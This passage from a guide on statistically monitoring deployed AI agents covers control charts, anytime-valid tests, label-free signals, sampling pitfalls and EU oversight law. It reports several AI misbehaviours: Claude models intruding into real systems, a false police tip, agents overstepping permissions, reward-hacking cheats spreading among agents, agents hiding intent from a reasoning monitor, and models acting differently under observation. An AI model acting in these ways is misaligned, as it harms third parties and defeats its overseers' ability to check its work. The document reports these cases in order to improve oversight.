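Here *x*ₜ is the number of errors on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance halfway between the usual daily number and the number the retailer wants to detect. To detect a rise from one error a day to two, the retailer sets *k* to 1.5. A day with three errors adds 1.5 to the sum, and a day with none subtracts 1.5. The sum never falls below zero, so a long period with few errors cannot offset a later run of errors. The chart signals when the sum reaches a threshold *h*, which is 5 in this example.

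An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is an average in which older days count for less and less:

*z*ₜ = *λx*ₜ + (1 − *λ*)*z*ₜ₋₁.

With *λ* at 0.2, today's count has a weight of 20 per cent, yesterday's has 16 per cent and the count from two days ago has 12.8 per cent. The table shows both charts over six days, with the EWMA starting at the usual one error a day.

| Day | Errors in 100 reviews | CUSUM | EWMA |
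|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 3 | 5.0 | 2.05 |

The CUSUM reaches its threshold on the sixth day. The EWMA also passes its limit, which is about 1.94 by the formula in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. A daily limit of four errors would not have produced a signal.

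With these settings, the CUSUM gives a false signal about every 285 days and a daily limit of five errors gives one about every 291 days, so the two charts can be compared fairly. The CUSUM detects a rise to 2 per cent in 9.5 days on average, compared with 20 for the daily limit, which spares the retailer about 200 additional wrong decisions. For a rise to 3 per cent, the CUSUM takes 4.0 days and the daily limit takes 5.5. For a rise to 5 per cent, both take about two days.

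The textbook's figures for normally distributed measurements show the same pattern. After a shift of half a standard deviation, a Shewhart chart of single measurements takes 155 observations on average to signal, a CUSUM 38 and an EWMA 40. After a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly the fastest, at 2.0 observations against 2.6 for the CUSUM and 2.4 for the EWMA. Organisations therefore often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together.

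### Repeated tests and anytime-valid methods

Someone who knows ordinary statistics but not control charts might instead use a daily significance test, which would raise too many false alarms. If each test checks whether the error rate differs from 1 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 independent daily tests is 79 per cent. Testing all the data collected so far does not help either, because someone who keeps checking such a test is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong, as Zhou and colleagues note in their work on adaptive audits. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap for anyone who monitors a stable model.

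Li found that a rolling test at the 5 per cent level, repeated after every observation, signalled a change in 75 per cent of streams in one dataset and 67 per cent in another, although none of those streams had changed.

Anytime-valid methods remain reliable no matter how often someone checks the results. Zhou and colleagues describe their method as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the system is good enough. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, no matter when the auditor stops.

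For the refund agent, the claim is that the error rate is at most 1 per cent, and the simplest bet against it is that the rate is 3 per cent. Each wrong decision in the sample multiplies the stake by 3 (0.03/0.01), and each correct one multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.97/0.99). A day with three errors in 100 decisions multiplies the stake by about 3.7, and a third such day in a row takes it past 20. An ordinary day with one error multiplies it by 0.4.

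Ordinary days make long-term monitoring harder because they shrink the stake. After ten of them it is about 0.0001, and an alarm would then require ten days with three errors each, instead of three such days. Resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1 solves this and turns the method into a form of CUSUM. The guarantee is then weaker, because false alarms will eventually occur and only the average time between them has a guaranteed minimum. Zhou and colleagues also offer versions of their test that allow for a change partway through.

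The evidence on detection speed is mixed. Farran's monitor detected changes about as often as the best alternatives in a standard simulation, but took much longer when the drift affected only part of the data. Li compared a betting method with Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM that needs calibration on separate data. Both methods kept false alarms rare. On one dataset, the betting method detected the mild change of grader in 97 per cent of runs and Page–Hinkley in 8 per cent. On the other, the betting method detected it in 83 per cent and Page–Hinkley in 40 per cent.

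The guarantees also depend on assumptions that live data may break. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied anytime-valid change detectors to real streams of forecasts, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The refund bets assume that each sampled decision has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, whatever happened before. If requests are always harder after a holiday, the alarm may correctly indicate an error rate above 1 per cent without showing whether the agent has deteriorated.

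### Monitoring without reviewed cases

All the charts so far rely on reviewed decisions. Label-free monitoring tracks figures the retailer can calculate without a reviewer, such as the share of requests the agent pays, the average refund or the number of records it opens. It can cover all 2,000 decisions a day at almost no cost. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, error-based methods detect falls in performance directly but need correct answers for comparison. Data-based methods don't need correct answers, but the shifts they detect may not affect performance.

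Suppose the agent normally pays 70 per cent of requests. With 2,000 requests, the three-sigma limits are about 3 percentage points either side of that. If the error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent and all the new errors are wrong payments, the share paid rises to 72 per cent, and a signal would take about seven days to appear. If half the new errors are wrong refusals, the share doesn't change. A delivery firm that breaks more parcels than usual could push the share to 75 per cent without the agent making any more mistakes.

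*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) observes that a monitor detects drift quickly if its chosen signal matches the change that later occurs, and may have almost no power if it does not. The right signal can also differ between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules for detecting drift in long conversations with GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to two other models. A label-free rule raised an alarm in 11 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B, but also in 6 of 12 stable ones. A CUSUM of another score detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A retailer that changes its agent's model would have to set the limits for such rules again.

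*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. The model ran in observe-only mode at Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, from October 2021 to September 2022, covering 3,035 emergency visits. The team drew monthly control charts of both the model's performance and the patients' characteristics. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell below its control limits, perhaps because COVID-19 restrictions and treatment were changing. The performance charts stayed within their limits, with an average AUROC of 0.78. An alarm based on admissions alone would have prompted a search for a decline that the performance charts did not show.

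However, those charts could have detected only a large decline. With about 250 visits a month and 13.4 per cent of cultures positive, the monthly AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 from chance alone, and the observed values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. Three-sigma limits would be about 0.15 either side of the average, so a lasting fall to 0.70 could have gone unnoticed for months.

Label-free signals are most useful when true outcomes arrive late or reviews are scarce. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends methods that target harmful shifts, so that benign ones do not trigger a costly response. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference, which combines human and model labels, to monitoring. When the researchers gave a question-answering model harder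 prompts, this method raised the alarm sooner. It helped more when the labelling model was more accurate.

### Two declines in Claude's performance

The best-documented cases of drift in language-model products are in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), which describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August, a bug began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. Two other bugs had appeared on 25 and 26 August.

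Early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Sampling live work would also have been slow to detect the first stage. If half of the misrouted requests had gone wrong, a refund agent's error rate would have risen from 1 to 1.4 per cent, and a chart with a limit of four errors would have taken about 19 days to signal. With 16 per cent of requests misrouted, the chart would almost certainly have signalled on the first day.

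The second decline happened although the model had not changed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, the company had made three changes to the coding product around the model. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session left idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

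Fixed tests did not catch these faults in time. The idle-session bug passed code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product. A test that runs each case straight through would never trigger it. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing, and a 3 per cent drop appeared in one evaluation only when Anthropic ran a broader set and removed instructions line by line. The retailer's 500 test cases would also miss any situation they do not contain, which is a good reason to keep sampling live work even when the nightly results look stable.

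### Responding to an alarm

Most alarms from a sensitive chart are false. If the agent deteriorates about twice a year, a chart that gives a false signal every 54 days produces more than three false alarms for each real one. The first response to an alarm should therefore do little harm if nothing is wrong. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* found that the automatic reaction to alarms had done the damage in its forecasting system. It also found that none of the detection methods it considered came with a response that limited the harm from a false alarm.

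To confirm the signal, a senior clerk can recheck the four or more errors and look at the latest verdicts on old decisions, in case the reviewers' judgements have shifted. Clerks can then review another 300 of that day's decisions, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. If the retailer treats six or more errors among these 300 as confirmation, it will confirm a true rise to 3 per cent about 89 per cent of the time and a false alarm about 8 per cent of the time. The errors that triggered the alarm should not count towards the six, because they are the reason the retailer is checking that day.

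Once the retailer confirms the problem, it can move the affected refunds back to prepare-for-approval. If the errors all involve photographs, it can hold only the requests that include them. If clerks miss 25 per cent of 60 bad decisions a day, 15 will still get through.

The retailer can look for the cause while approval is required. The fixed test cases show whether to start with the agent or with the incoming work, and a dated record of changes to the model, instructions and tools narrows the search. Anthropic admits that in 2025 it had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. Sometimes it makes sense to undo a change before proving that it caused the problem. Anthropic undid one on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug on that model.

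The retailer also has to repair past errors, which began before the alarm. Farran criticises methods that treat the time of the alarm as the time of the change. A CUSUM gives a rough estimate of when the change began, because the sum usually starts to climb about then. It also gives an estimate of the new error rate, which is *k* plus the final sum divided by the number of days it has been above zero. In the six-day example this is 1.5 + 5/6, or about 2.3 errors per 100 decisions. Over 12,000 decisions, that is about 280 wrong ones, of which the clerks' samples contained only 14. To find the others, the retailer has to search its records for whatever the 14 have in common. It then has to pay the customers it wrongly refused and decide which wrong payments are worth recovering. After the 2026 decline, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all its subscribers, which compensated people without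 identifying who had been affected.

The textbook suggests restarting the CUSUM at half its threshold instead of zero after a fix, in case the fix did not work. In its example, this cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average time between false signals falls only from 465 observations to 430.

The retailer should decide all this before the first alarm, including who can restore approval at weekends. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after its development and concluded that monitoring was easier to act on when a hospital had linked it to a corrective procedure. Few of those studies monitored a system in live use, so the conclusion rests more on informed judgement than on a measured effect.

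## Failures that sampling misses

A chart of sampled decisions tracks an average error rate, so it can stay stable even when the retailer suffers a serious failure.

### Rare severe errors

Suppose the refund agent misreads a decimal point once in 10,000 decisions and pays $6,000 instead of $60. A random sample of 300 decisions has about a 3 per cent chance of containing such a payment. At 2,000 decisions a day, the error happens about every five days, and each error has a one in twenty chance of being in the clerks' daily sample of 100. On average, the clerks first see one after 100 days, by which time the agent has made 20 such errors and overpaid about $119,000.

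Even then, a control chart would count it as a single error, the same as a $5 mistake. The retailer therefore needs a separate rule that any single error above a certain size starts an investigation. Relying on a larger sample instead would be impractical, because the clerks would have to review about 30,000 decisions, or 300 days' work at their current rate, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these payments.

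An automatic check on every payment works much better. If the harness blocks any refund larger than the price of the order, the decimal error can't happen. To find errors that nobody foresaw, the retailer can run a cheap filter over all its records and then carefully review whatever the filter flags.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind. During security tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have been online, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident.

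Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of the four. Finding four known incidents again is weak evidence that the filter misses little, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four one time in 16.

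A search after the fact also cannot undo an intrusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. For severe errors, checking every action and stopping the bad ones is the best available answer, although the classifier also misses some.

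### Work in the wrong risk class

Organisations usually sample low-consequence work lightly, so a consequential case mislabelled as low-consequence gets little attention. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form with an invented sighting near the scene and submitted it.

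According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A made-up form entry would do little harm on most web pages, so the consequence here depended on the page, which nobody had chosen.

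Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police, who say they learned of it on 7 October, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and describes all the cases it found as having minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, the impact was low because the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, not because of Anthropic's oversight.

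A list of forbidden actions leaves everything else allowed. It is safer to list what the agent may do, such as reading pages, and block or escalate the rest. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

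The retailer could make a similar mistake with replies about delivery dates, which it treats as low-consequence. A customer who asks when a replacement kettle will arrive may mention that the first one gave them an electric shock. If the agent gives the right date and ignores the shock, a clerk who checks only the date will pass the reply. The clerk should therefore also check whether each sampled case belongs in the low-consequence class. But if one reply in 500 is in the wrong class, a sample of 300 has only a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one. The retailer should therefore also run a classifier over every incoming message to look for reports of injury.

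### Small harms and harms to one group

Some errors are too small for a reviewer to count. Suppose a rounding fault makes every refund 50 cents short. The retailer pays about 1,400 refunds a day, so customers lose $700 a day, or more than $250,000 a year. If the definition of a bad decision ignores differences under a dollar, the clerks will mark all these refunds as correct however many they review. They should instead record how far each payment is from the right amount, and the retailer should track the average, which would make the fault obvious from the first day's sample.

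A harm can also be large for a small group but barely change the overall error rate. Suppose 2 per cent of customers write in Polish, and the agent wrongly refuses 20 per cent of their requests while its error rate on all other requests stays at 1 per cent. Eight Polish speakers a day lose a refund they are owed, but the overall error rate rises only to about 1.4 per cent. A daily chart with a limit of four errors would take about 19 days to signal, and reviewers could not tell from the signal that the problem was with requests in Polish.

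On average, only two of the 100 sampled decisions concern Polish requests, so the clerks will find a wrong refusal of one only about once every two and a half days. If they instead sample ten of the 40 Polish requests separately each day, they will find about two a day. The retailer has to choose the groups beforehand, and it may have no record of some relevant characteristics, such as disability. Complaints can suggest groups to check, though people who struggle to write to the retailer may also complain less.

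### Errors that appear later or across several actions

A clerk who reviews a refund the same evening sees only the evidence available that day. If 3 per cent of decisions are wrong but a third of the errors show up only when the carrier's report arrives a month later, even a perfect reviewer will find an error rate of 2 per cent. To measure the rest, the retailer can review a random part of each day's sample again after the reports arrive. By then the agent will have made another 60,000 decisions, so the retailer may also want to cap how much the agent can pay out on evidence that takes a month to check.

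Other errors arise only from several actions combined. When a customer splits a $380 claim into two of $190, each refund looks fine by itself. If clerks sample one decision in twenty, they have about a one in 400 chance of drawing both halves, and even then they may not notice the connection. Sampling customers instead of decisions solves this, because the clerk then sees the customer's whole history. For an agent that works in many steps, the equivalent is sampling whole runs.

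In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents exceed their permission during a task when no attacker is involved. This "drift" happens within one task, unlike the drift that control charts detect. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. A reviewer who reads only the email would find nothing wrong with it, and one who sees only the mailbox search cannot tell whether the task required it.

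The benchmark contains 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that breaks the limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 92 per cent of its runs but overstepped the limits in 57 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3 per cent, largely because it seldom completed the tasks.

Cao and colleagues designed the tasks as a stress test, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. People who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 per cent, which suggests that some overstepping was hard to avoid. But in 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded within the limits. The results are good evidence that a finished product can look right even when the steps behind it were wrong, and that reviewers need the full log.

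### Errors that cluster

Related cases carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If a supplier's faulty barcode causes one wrong refund, the next refund for that supplier is more likely to be wrong too, and reviewing it reveals little that is new. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Suppose the clerks draw *b* decisions from each group, and *ρ* (no longer utilisation) is the correlation between decisions in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong together. The design effect is

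1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*.

Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the number of independent reviews that would be equally informative.

Suppose the clerks, for convenience, pull 300 decisions in 30 batches of ten, each batch from one supplier. With *ρ* at 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 300 reviews give only as much information as about 107 independent ones. If the reviews find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 2.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Drawing the 300 decisions one at a time from the whole list avoids this loss of precision.

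Agents that read one another's work can also create clusters of failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code always failed it, and told them not to write code just to pass the test. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

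In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

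That comparison alone doesn't prove that agents copied their neighbours, because the agents in a network also shared a problem, and some problems may lead to more cheating than others. Vaid's controlled experiments make copying the more likely explanation. When a shared record contained one teammate's accepted cheat, 96 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 44 per cent when it contained none. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

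When failures cluster like this, the choice of sample is critical. Suppose a company runs 40 teams of 16 agents, and every agent in four of the teams has picked up the same cheat. A reviewer who checks all 32 agents in two randomly chosen teams has an 81 per cent chance of seeing no cheating. Drawing the 32 agents individually at random from all 40 teams reduces that chance to about 3 per cent for the same amount of work.

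Errors can also cluster in time. Nearly a third of the agents in Vaid's networks cheated, but all 3,055 followed the rule on the next problem. A sample from that problem alone would have put the cheating rate below 0.1 per cent. The retailer should therefore keep sampling every day and after every change in the work.

Finding an error does not always stop agents from copying it. Vaid also tested an AI reviewer that correctly rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated anyway. Warnings helped more. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, 12 per cent of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30 per cent. If the refund agent consults past decisions as precedents, the retailer should remove a wrong refund from those records as soon as a clerk finds it, and check the later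 decisions that relied on it. Vaid did not test removal, but it would keep the agent from seeing the wrong decision and copying it in later cases.

### Systems that behave differently under observation

A random sample represents the remaining work only if selection is unrelated to how the agent handles each case. Suppose the retailer marks 5 per cent of requests for audit when they arrive, and the agent can see the mark. The agent might open more records for those requests and get 1 per cent of them wrong, compared with 5 per cent of the others. The true error rate would then be 4.8 per cent, but the clerks would measure 1 per cent. Marking more requests doesn't correct the measurement, because the agent still handles the unmarked ones differently.

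*EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that recognises a test may behave better because of it, or worse because it treats the consequences as unreal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which every model tested internally distinguished evaluation from ordinary use. It is hard to measure how well a model recognises tests because, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), what a model writes about being tested can be only weakly related to what researchers detect inside it.

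These findings mainly concern tests, where the whole situation is artificial. Live work gives the agent fewer clues that it is being checked, and the retailer can remove the most important one by drawing the sample at random after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot adjust its work to the selection. If the agent works more carefully on every case because any of them might be reviewed, the sample still measures its error rate correctly, although the rate may rise if the retailer stops sampling.

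The sample must be drawn from all the work. If clerks never review weekend decisions, the agent could learn that pattern, and even if it doesn't, the sample will miss any weekend errors. The log must also come from the harness, because an agent that writes its own account of a case can leave things out. The agent may also come to recognise the 500 fixed test cases that the retailer runs every night, which random selection can't prevent. If the agent does much better on those than on sampled live work, it may be recognising them, or they may simply be easier.

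### Inspection games and penalties

Unpredictable checks can also deter people from cheating. In the simplest inspection game, a person gains *G* by cheating, and an inspector audits a share *a* of the work and imposes a penalty *P* on any cheating found. If the cheater keeps the gain either way, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*aP* > *G*.

Suppose a clerk could gain $60 by approving a friend's false claim. If auditors check 5 per cent of decisions, the penalty has to be equivalent to a loss of more than $1,200 to deter the clerk. If they recognise only 75 per cent of the false claims they check, it has to exceed $1,600.

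Once nobody cheats, audits find nothing, so a retailer that reconsiders its audit budget every month will be tempted to cut it, which makes cheating profitable again. In equilibrium, people cheat just often enough to make an audit worth its cost. If an audit costs $1 and catching a false claim saves $40, they cheat 2.5 per cent of the time. A heavier penalty lets the retailer audit less but doesn't change how often people cheat, because that depends only on the retailer's costs and savings. To stop the cheating, the retailer has to commit to keeping its audit rate above *G*/*P* even when audits find nothing.

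The threat of an audit deters only someone who foresees the penalty and would be worse off for it. A language model has no salary to lose, and a model with fixed weights carries nothing from one session to the next unless the harness stores it. Developers can use audit results as penalties in training, which changes the model, but not always as intended. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which agents trained against a monitor of their written reasoning kept cheating and concealed their intent in that reasoning.

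Telling agents about audits and penalties can reduce cheating. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents were told in the shared record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and that the teammate had been penalised. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Because the agents were told of the reversal and the penalty together, the penalty may have had no effect. Vaid also did not vary the audit rate or the size of the penalty, so the experiment does not show whether agents respond to the product *aP* as the game assumes. In any case, about two-thirds of the agents still cheated, so such notices are not a reliable deterrent.

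Penalties make more sense for the people and companies responsible for a system. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that penalize researchers who cannot explain the AI-written work they are responsible for. These researchers must pause the work's development and any release that depends on it. After repeated failures, their unit is suspended from releasing anything and must withdraw affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more carefully, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully.

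The retailer can apply the same principle in its contract with the agent's supplier. If the supplier pays only for the errors found in a 5 per cent sample, it bears a twentieth of the loss and has little reason to fix a fault that costs $60 per error. Charging the supplier $1,200 for each sampled error would make it bear the full expected loss.

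## What law and official guidance require of human oversight

For some decisions, the law determines how much of an AI agent's work a person has to see. The two most relevant laws are the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes about people by itself. Singapore has published voluntary guidance specifically for AI agents.

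| Decision or action | Source of the rule | Must a person approve every case? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, but people must be able to intervene, override and stop the system | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Action based on remote biometric identification | AI Act, Article 14(5) | Yes, two people, with an exemption for some police and border work | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
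| Decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing a loan | GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies, in which case the person can usually demand human review | In force |
| Sensitive action by an AI agent | Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Only at checkpoints that the organisation defines | Voluntary |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules cover only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an independent assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as selecting job applicants or scoring people's creditworthiness. The refund agent fits neither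 description, so under this Act the retailer can use any of the four patterns for refunds.

A system's risk class depends on the purpose stated by its provider, the company that supplies it. If a provider advertises an agent for all kinds of office work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the agent's purpose. A retailer that used its refund agent to rank job applicants could itself take on a provider's duties.

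Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human approver does not take a system out of the high-risk class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which remains high-risk even if a manager signs off the final hire. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively.

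None of the Act's duties under Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that starts using a hiring system in November 2027 and does not change its design may therefore never have to meet these requirements. Much will depend on whether a routine update to the underlying model counts as a significant change.

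### The power to intervene

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and bring the system to a safe stop. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which it is used.

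For most high-risk systems, the power to intervene is enough, and exception escalation is lawful if overseers can also step in on cases the system did not refer. Sampling is harder to justify by itself. A recruiter who finds a wrongly rejected applicant in a sample can restore the application while the job is open, but not after someone else has been hired. Article 14, on its most natural reading, requires sampling to be combined with live monitoring and limited to decisions that people can still reverse.

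The amended Act also lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, under a testing plan. An observe-only run on live job applications would probably count as such a test.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This amounts to prepare-for-approval with two approvers. If each reviewer independently accepts 25 per cent of wrong matches, both will accept about 6 per cent. The real improvement is likely to be smaller, because the reviewers will often be wrong about the same faces.

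The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Article 26 adds a weaker protection for police searches of recorded material. The police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's match. One officer who weighs the match against other evidence could satisfy this requirement.

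Article 26 mainly concerns deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A recruiter who is not allowed to overrule a ranking would lack the required authority. The Omnibus softened the Act's general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding, but deployers of high-risk systems still need competent overseers.

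Otherwise, deployers can organise the work as they like. They must monitor how the system operates and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. This is a stronger response than returning the system to prepare-for-approval, which suits a rise in refund errors.

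### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. Random samples of completed work would be a good way to meet the requirement, but the article does not prescribe them or set a sample size. It also does not require anyone to approve individual cases.

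The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the article as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of some high-risk products. But its practical effect is doubtful for now, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans.

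### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR can treat a decision differently because a person took part in it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, Article 22 applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects that person. Refusing a loan has such an effect, closing a customer's account might, and refusing a $60 refund probably doesn't.

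The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR applies to each decision separately. If a lender samples 5 per cent of its automated refusals, the other 95 per cent are still solely automated, and so are the sampled ones when they take effect. Under exception escalation, every decision the system does not refer to a person is also solely automated. For significant decisions, only prepare-for-approval avoids the Article 22 restriction, and only if the reviewer has a real influence on the outcome. An observe-only system makes no decisions about people, so Article 22 does not restrict it, but the GDPR's other rules still cover the personal data it reads.

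Article 22's exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision fully if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This resembles exception escalation, with the person's request as the trigger.

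In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency, supplied a negative assessment. SCHUFA argued that it only did preparatory work and that the lender made the decision.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that people could lose the protection of Article 22 if the score were considered preparatory and only the bank's act counted as a decision. A low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", so in practice the outcome was fixed before anyone at the bank looked at the application.

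According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the ruling means that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects, and that it can reach the company that supplies the score as well as the one that uses it. The ruling did not make credit scoring unlawful. The law firm Michalsons explains that the CJEU returned the case to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

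Suppose the retailer lets customers pay in instalments and sends applications with a high fraud score to a clerk. If the clerk investigates these applications and often approves them, the score only selects cases for review. But if the clerk refuses nearly all of them, the score may be the decision, even though the clerk signs each refusal.

The court did not set a percentage, and frequent agreement with the score is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. The retailer would have a stronger defence if its records showed that clerks looked at other evidence, had the authority to approve flagged applications and sometimes used it.

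The European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Guidance for AI agents

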